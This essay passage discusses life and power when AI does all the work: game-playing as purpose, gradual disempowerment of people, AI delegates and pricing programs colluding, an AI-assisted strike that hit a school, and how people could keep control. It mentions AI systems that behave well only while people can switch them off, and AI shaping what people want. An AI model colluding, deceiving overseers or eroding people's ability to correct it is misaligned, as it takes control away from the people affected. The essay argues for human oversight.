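Christopher Yorke objects that we can't say which games would keep people happy for ever. People would eventually solve simple games like noughts and crosses, lose interest in games of pure chance, and perhaps exhaust even chess if they had endless time to study it. Danaher replies that each game could be fun until people had mastered it, and that they could keep inventing more. A machine's solution to chess might also be far too complicated for a human to learn. *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games* adds that we already play what Suits called open games, which have no winning position, such as when two people try to keep a table-tennis rally going.

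A more serious worry is that a purpose chosen only for the sake of having one is hollow. *Grasshopper Theology*, a Christian response to Suits, argues that games matter only because the players say they do. Jason Polak, a reader of Lederman's essay, thinks that most people couldn't find real meaning in anything that served no purpose beyond the game. Suits saw the problem himself. *Utopia is Intelligible and Game-Playing is What Makes Utopia Intelligible* (2016) discusses three visions in Suits's book, which it calls oblivion, delusion and "really magnificent games". In the vision of delusion, people can't bear to think they are only playing, so they convince themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

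Lederman replies to Polak that academics have no special talent for finding meaning in hobbies and may even be worse at it because they love their jobs. He isn't a particularly good rock climber, but he regards climbing as part of who he is. People can also start something for one reason and continue for another. Someone might join a choir because he has nothing to do on Tuesdays, but a year later he might care a great deal about singing Bach well, and that purpose wouldn't be hollow to him.

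These replies show that chosen purposes can be absorbing, but nothing outside the game depends on the result. A choir that sings badly gives its audience a dull evening, but nobody drowns, as they could if a lifeboat crew rowed badly. Danaher argues that people have an almost unlimited capacity to turn wants into needs, so they may soon pursue status as urgently as their ancestors pursued food. That would make games feel more serious but also bring back some of the anxiety and disappointment that a solved world was supposed to remove.

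### Being needed and being wanted

A volunteer at a food bank might discover that a machine has been unpacking and repacking her boxes every night. Even if nobody had gone hungry and she had still enjoyed the company, she would probably be dismayed, because she wanted to help and not just to feel helpful. This suggests that people value contributing for its own sake, as Lederman says of service. It doesn't show how much they should value it, and nobody should keep other people hungry in order to feed them.

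People can want to contribute without wishing for more suffering. When doctors eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, vaccinators lost work that had saved many lives. A vaccinator could miss that work badly and still be horrified at the thought of bringing the disease back. Lederman's charge of narcissism would apply to someone who wanted the disease back, but not to someone who only felt the loss, as Lederman himself does.

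People would still have needs such as hunger in a solved world, though machines could meet them. Someone who wants to cook for a hungry friend wants to be the one who feeds him, which doesn't mean she wants him to be hungry. If a machine's dinner would be slightly better, he will probably still accept hers happily because he likes her. But if he needs an operation, he could die if she performs it instead of a machine. Wanting to provide the help oneself is reasonable when the person being helped freely accepts the worse result.

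Being wanted is different from being needed. When a teacher is ill, the school needs a replacement, and any competent one will do. A party would go ahead without a particular guest, but the host may want her and nobody else. Better machines reduce the need for people without directly reducing the wish for a particular person. Bostrom told Bi that customers might still insist on a human priest, prostitute or politician. But a customer who wants any human can replace one with another, so those jobs offer much less security than a friend's affection does.

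AI may compete with people even in providing affection. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for Clearer Thinking, says a friend still prefers to discuss her problems with him but knows people who would rather talk to an AI. Greenberg thinks a companion that wasn't conscious would lack much of what makes conversation meaningful. Bostrom suspects that people would get used to such a companion and stop asking whether it was conscious. He also wonders whether the objection is just older people's usual reaction to new habits.

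Being wanted is also spread less evenly than being needed. A bad-tempered plumber has a place in his town because he can fix the boiler, and over the years some of his customers may grow fond of him. In a world that didn't need his work, people would have to like him from the start. Machines could keep him company, but they couldn't make his neighbours want him around.

Some acts would still be his alone. He would have to do his own forgiving and mourning, as well as his own apologizing and consenting. If he promised his dying grandmother that he would visit her grave, sending a robot with flowers wouldn't keep the promise. If his religion requires a fast, nobody else can fast for him. A machine could give him excellent arguments about whether God exists, but he would have to make up his own mind. Lederman adds the work of becoming a particular person, with one's own kind of patience, humour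 and taste. In Bostrom's world, people could adjust even these traits with a treatment, but they would still have to decide what sort of person to be.

Most of these acts take little time. A fast may last a day, and forgiving someone may take an afternoon. They would therefore fill a long life only if people spent far more time on each other than they do now.

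## Political power when human work is not needed

The bad-tempered plumber's neighbours had to stay on reasonable terms with him while he was the only person who could fix the boiler. Being needed gave him bargaining power as well as a place in the town. Populations have bargaining power over their governments for the same reason. A government that depends on taxes loses money when its citizens are too ill or too angry to work, and it can't fight a war if its soldiers go home. If machines did the work and the fighting, people could lose some of their safety along with their sense of purpose. Bostrom simply assumes that this problem does not arise in his solved world.

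### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future bit by bit, without any sudden takeover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly by deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. The institutions also depend on people's work and thinking, so they have to treat people well enough to get it.
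3. If AI replaces the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The institutions affect each other, so when one drifts away from what people want, it pulls the others with it.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will permanently lose the ability to influence what happens or to command resources, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

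None of this requires AI systems that seek power, as the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out.

The dependence in the second step is easy to overlook because every society has had it. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the government in Leipzig, East Germany. The police and soldiers in the city could have fired on them but held back, and the regime collapsed within weeks. A government with machines for soldiers would not depend on people being willing to shoot.

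A hypothetical town with one large factory shows how the drift could spread. The company needs healthy workers who can read, so it supports the local school and hospital. Then robots replace the workers, and the company needs a bigger power line more than a school. The council used to depend on residents' taxes but now depends on the company's, so it builds the power line. An AI writes the local news site, which is funded by the company's advertising, and explains there why the decision was sensible. Residents who read only that site may well agree. Nobody wishes the residents harm, and each decision looks reasonable to the person who makes it.

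### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that depend on oil revenue. A government with enough oil can pay its officials and police without taxing its citizens much, so it has less reason to bargain with them or invest in their skills. The Gulf states have been generous to their citizens, often giving them government jobs, but those citizens can't vote their rulers out.

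The comparison with oil states can both overstate and understate the political risk from AI. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that countries with good institutions may keep them when new money arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and tax inspectors. Even the most autocratic oil state needs people to run its ministries, guard its palaces and break up demonstrations. A government with capable enough AI could do without people in all these jobs, so it would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does.

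On the other hand, AI could make a country far richer than oil ever has. If output grew a hundredfold, a government could give everyone today's average income for 1% of the total. But it might not do so, even at that low cost. Rich countries haven't ended extreme poverty abroad, though by some estimates it would cost them less than 1% of their income.

### Owners, voters and faithful machines

Owning the machines would help people keep political power without working, especially if everyone had a share. But owners rely on courts and police to enforce their rights, so their position is only as secure as the state's willingness to protect it. Their power can also shrink without anyone taking their property.

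Suppose people own 90% of all wealth, and the other 10% belongs to companies that AI systems run and no person owns. All wealth earns 10% a year. The companies reinvest everything they earn, while people spend half of what they earn, so people's wealth grows by only 5% a year. After 48 years the companies own more than half of all wealth, even though people are about ten times richer than when they started. Laws could prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems may own, but somebody would have to keep such laws in force against increasingly wealthy opponents.

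People could vote for such laws. Politicians compete for pensioners' votes, which shows that voters can protect themselves without working. But workers also have reasons to support pensioners, who include their parents, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to lose influence too. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes and mutinies, but it would risk much less if it didn't need anyone's work.

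The historical evidence is mixed on whether people get political rights because governments need their help. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in early 1918, when the war effort depended on almost everyone. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such emergency.

Another hope is that everyone could have an AI system that faithfully represents them. It could read every proposed law and negotiate for them without getting tired. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose such AI delegates, because people alone may not be able to keep up.

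Faithful delegates might still produce results that none of their users want. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to get their users the best tables. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and other programs raise prices because demand looks high. Each system does what its users asked, but by the end of the evening, restaurants with no free bookings have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner. Something similar can already happen with pricing programs, which can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other.

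Better delegates could also solve this problem, because they could agree on a rule against phantom bookings much faster than people could. Whether they would keep to it depends on who enforces it and whether a delegate can do better for its user by cheating. Making each delegate loyal to one person doesn't settle either condition.

People might also see the danger and agree to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be difficult, because any company or country that held back would fear losing to the others. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds their scenario implausible because it includes only feedback that makes things worse and describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Workers organise, voters turn against parties, and people fight over new technology. He also thinks that some of the most serious disruption may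 come from people's expectation of powerful AI, and not only from the AI itself. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, withdraw their money before they know whether it will.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but a general strike would stop being a serious threat if machines did all the work. People who want guarantees therefore have good reason to demand them early, while employers and governments still need their work. But the early stages may be pleasant, and people whose medical care is improving and whose bills are falling have little reason to strike.

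### Delegation that people can take back

People can let AI make decisions without becoming powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control, describes three stages. People first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence over what happens, and finally lose every realistic way of regaining it. The paper defines disempowerment as permanent only at the last stage, which people can reach while alive and prosperous. Before then, they may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institutions around it.

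Suppose two cities let the same AI run all their traffic lights. The first keeps its old control room, and once a year its engineers switch the AI off and manage the traffic themselves for a day. The second sells the control room and lets its engineers go. Both have delegated the same work, but only the first can take it back. To keep that option, it accepts a day of worse traffic each year and pays the salaries of engineers who mostly have nothing to do.

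Sienicki and Sienicki write the underlying problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here t is time, and the gap grows whenever AI's abilities improve faster than people's means of evaluating, monitoring and stopping it. The paper treats the formula as shorthand because there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. A growing gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since people may have had more control than they needed, and a constant gap may already be dangerous.

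This account explains why two societies that rely equally on AI may face very different dangers. But it is hard to apply, because a legal right to take power back can outlast the practical ability to do so. Citizens might still hold elections when no candidate could run the electricity supply without the AI. People may also lose the skills they would need, as some doctors seem to when software helps them. The only convincing way to find out whether people can still take control back is to do it now and then, as the first city does.

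### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They did so with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to strike. Anthropic's Claude provided an extra layer of reasoning inside it, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

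The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that processes that used to take hours or days now take seconds with AI. Some of that speed saved lives, because threat warnings now reach aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. No human could pass on a warning that fast, and pilots lose nothing by letting a machine do it.

Choosing what to bomb is different. The US military could easily have staffed a real review of 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At half an hour per target, that takes 500 hours, or about 42 people each working one 12-hour shift. One person approving the targets one after another would have had 86 seconds for each, but many people can review targets at once, and planners may have prepared some of the list long before. If reviewers had too little time, it was because someone chose to move that fast.

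Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that reviewers had so little time that it was hard to keep meaningful human control over what was struck. He also thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with winning. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Maven could help find the next target, but the people in charge still had to ask whether hitting it would achieve anything.

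### The school in Minab

A strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that at least 123 children died and that some reports put the total death toll as high as 175. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

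The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to journalists. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the account they gave Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures had shown for years that the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed the change, but nobody had entered it in the main targeting database.

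Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. The officials listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, the wrong classification and rushed timelines. Erfan's headline goes further than this evidence, since the newsletter also mentions staffing cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

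People make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that AI that simply copies what militaries already do can speed up that kind of error.

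Better software might have prevented the strike by comparing a database entry with recent satellite pictures, a check that software can do quickly and without tiring. But according to Lewis, militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. If he is right, one of the most important human failures came long before the strike, when people decided what the software should do.

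### When an approval counts

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are actually schools or homes. An officer who checks each one against the same faulty database the system used will approve all ten, however conscientious she is. She needs information that the system didn't use, such as a recent photograph or advice from an analyst who knows the area. Likewise, a doctor who makes all of a machine's mistakes can't catch any of them. The Washington Institute concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but they can do that only if they have an independent reason to doubt one.

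She also needs enough time to look, and the training to understand what she sees. Her refusal has to stop the strike, which it doesn't if a superior passes the target to someone else. She needs to find out afterwards what the missile hit. Lewis considers this last point the most important, because people who never check the results can't tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

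A practical test is to replace the officer with automatic approval and see whether the approved targets change. If they don't, her only contribution was to be someone to blame.

Some people believe that only a human being should decide to kill another, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. They consider the human decision necessary in itself. On this view, the officer who approves targets would need time and information even more, because someone who clicks "approve" on a target she hasn't considered has hardly made a decision.

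### Steering badly or being looked after well

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks people should keep control of every field, even where AI does the work better. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) starts from the axiom that "We (humans) should help humanity flourish." He observes that no intelligent species has ever left its own future to a much less capable one, so if AI becomes much more capable than people, people shouldn't expect it to let them decide.

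Loh concludes from this that people with both expertise and a commitment to humanity must take charge wherever AI could do serious damage, from banking to drinking water. He expects this to create more jobs than there are people to fill them. AI companies would then need to slow down until enough people could supervise their systems, and if they did not, disasters would force them to.

Loh's observation is true, but it rests on very few cases, and in none of them did the less capable species design the more capable one. Loh quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose only good example of a less intelligent being in control was a baby and its mother. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where they live and whether it is vaccinated, so the baby is protected more than it is in control. The example supports Loh's opponents at least as well as it supports him,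 because it suggests that someone who contributes nothing can be safe with a far more capable guardian who loves them.

His prediction about jobs holds only if people insist on human supervisors. If a water company with no human experts has lower bills and equally clean water, customers may prefer it, and the supervisors' jobs would then disappear like other jobs that machines do more cheaply. Disasters won't necessarily force anyone to slow down either. In the story of the factory town, people made a series of sensible decisions and no disaster occurred.

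It can still make sense for people to stay in charge even when they do it worse than AI would. Suppose that a society which leaves everything to AI has a 1% chance each year of permanently losing control, and that clumsy human supervision halves this risk. The chance of still being in control after a century is then 37% without supervision and 61% with it. Many people would accept slower progress and some avoidable mistakes in exchange. These numbers are invented, however, and supervision like that of the officer with 86 seconds would not halve the risk.

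*The human biological advantage over AI* (Stewart, 2024) gives another reason for people to lead. Stewart argues that only beings with a nervous system can feel pain and love, so only they can fully appreciate what their actions do to others. He thinks an AI system's ethics would be unreliable without such feelings. It is unclear whether he is right that no machine could ever feel anything. Feelings also haven't made human rulers reliable, since many have inflicted pain on others knowing what it was like. Even if his argument fails, the people who will bear the consequences of a decision have a claim to take part in it. Braverman makes a similar point about mathematics, where people judge what is worth having.

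The alternative is a system so well aligned with human interests that it protects people who contribute nothing. Parents, pension funds and nature reserves already protect those who can't repay them, but someone else oversees each of these protectors. Relatives or the courts can step in if a mother neglects her baby, and regulators watch pension funds. A superintelligence that ran everything would have no such oversight unless people arranged it in advance.

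People would also have to settle whose interests the system protects. A system that obeyed ten people would look after the other eight billion only as long as the ten wanted it to. Even a system that protected everyone's interests might change as it learned or as its makers updated it. People would be like a spouse with no income of her own, who may be happy but can't do much if her partner changes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person at someone else's mercy isn't free, however kind the other person is.

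Several arrangements would make people more secure. Independent AI systems could monitor each other, so that a change in one would be noticed. The AI's authority could expire every few years unless people renewed it. Engineers could practise running essential services without it. No small group should be able to rewrite the AI's instructions alone. Each of these arrangements requires some human work, even if only a few days a year, like jury service. So the safest version of being looked after still needs people to contribute. It differs from Loh's plan mainly in how many people have to supervise and how often.

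Nobody yet knows how to tell a trustworthy superintelligent system from one that behaves well only while people can switch it off. Until someone does, it would be reckless to give up that ability, even though people might be safe without any power under a system that was trustworthy enough.

### Directing what nobody understands

People often direct things they don't understand. An airline passenger can choose to fly to Lisbon without knowing how a jet engine works, but she needs to know what Lisbon is and be able to tell whether she has arrived. Mathematicians could likewise accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding it, if they understood the statement and trusted the program that checked the proof.

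Political decisions are harder because nobody can formally define "a good society" in a proof language such as Lean, and people disagree about what it means. If a superintelligence proposed a new tax system, citizens might still judge it by results they can recognise, such as whether they can afford a home or whether their neighbours seem frightened of the police. Even without understanding why the system worked, they could choose between proposals, try one in a single region, and go back if they disliked it.

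Judging policies by their results becomes much less meaningful if the same AI proposes the policy, predicts its effects and reports what happened. Voters would need a source of information that the AI didn't control, which might be other AI systems with different makers, or people who check the results themselves. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI systems can change in days, whereas laws and customs take months or years, so people could still be judging one policy after the AI had moved on to others.

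A capable enough system could also influence what people want. Kulveit and colleagues include culture among the institutions that might drift, since AI could write most of the stories people read and provide much of their company. If people then approved of everything the AI did, it might be because it served them well or because it had taught them to like whatever it did, and asking them wouldn't show which. For their approval to be good evidence that the AI served them well, society would have to keep some places, perhaps including schools, where people form their opinions mostly with each other.
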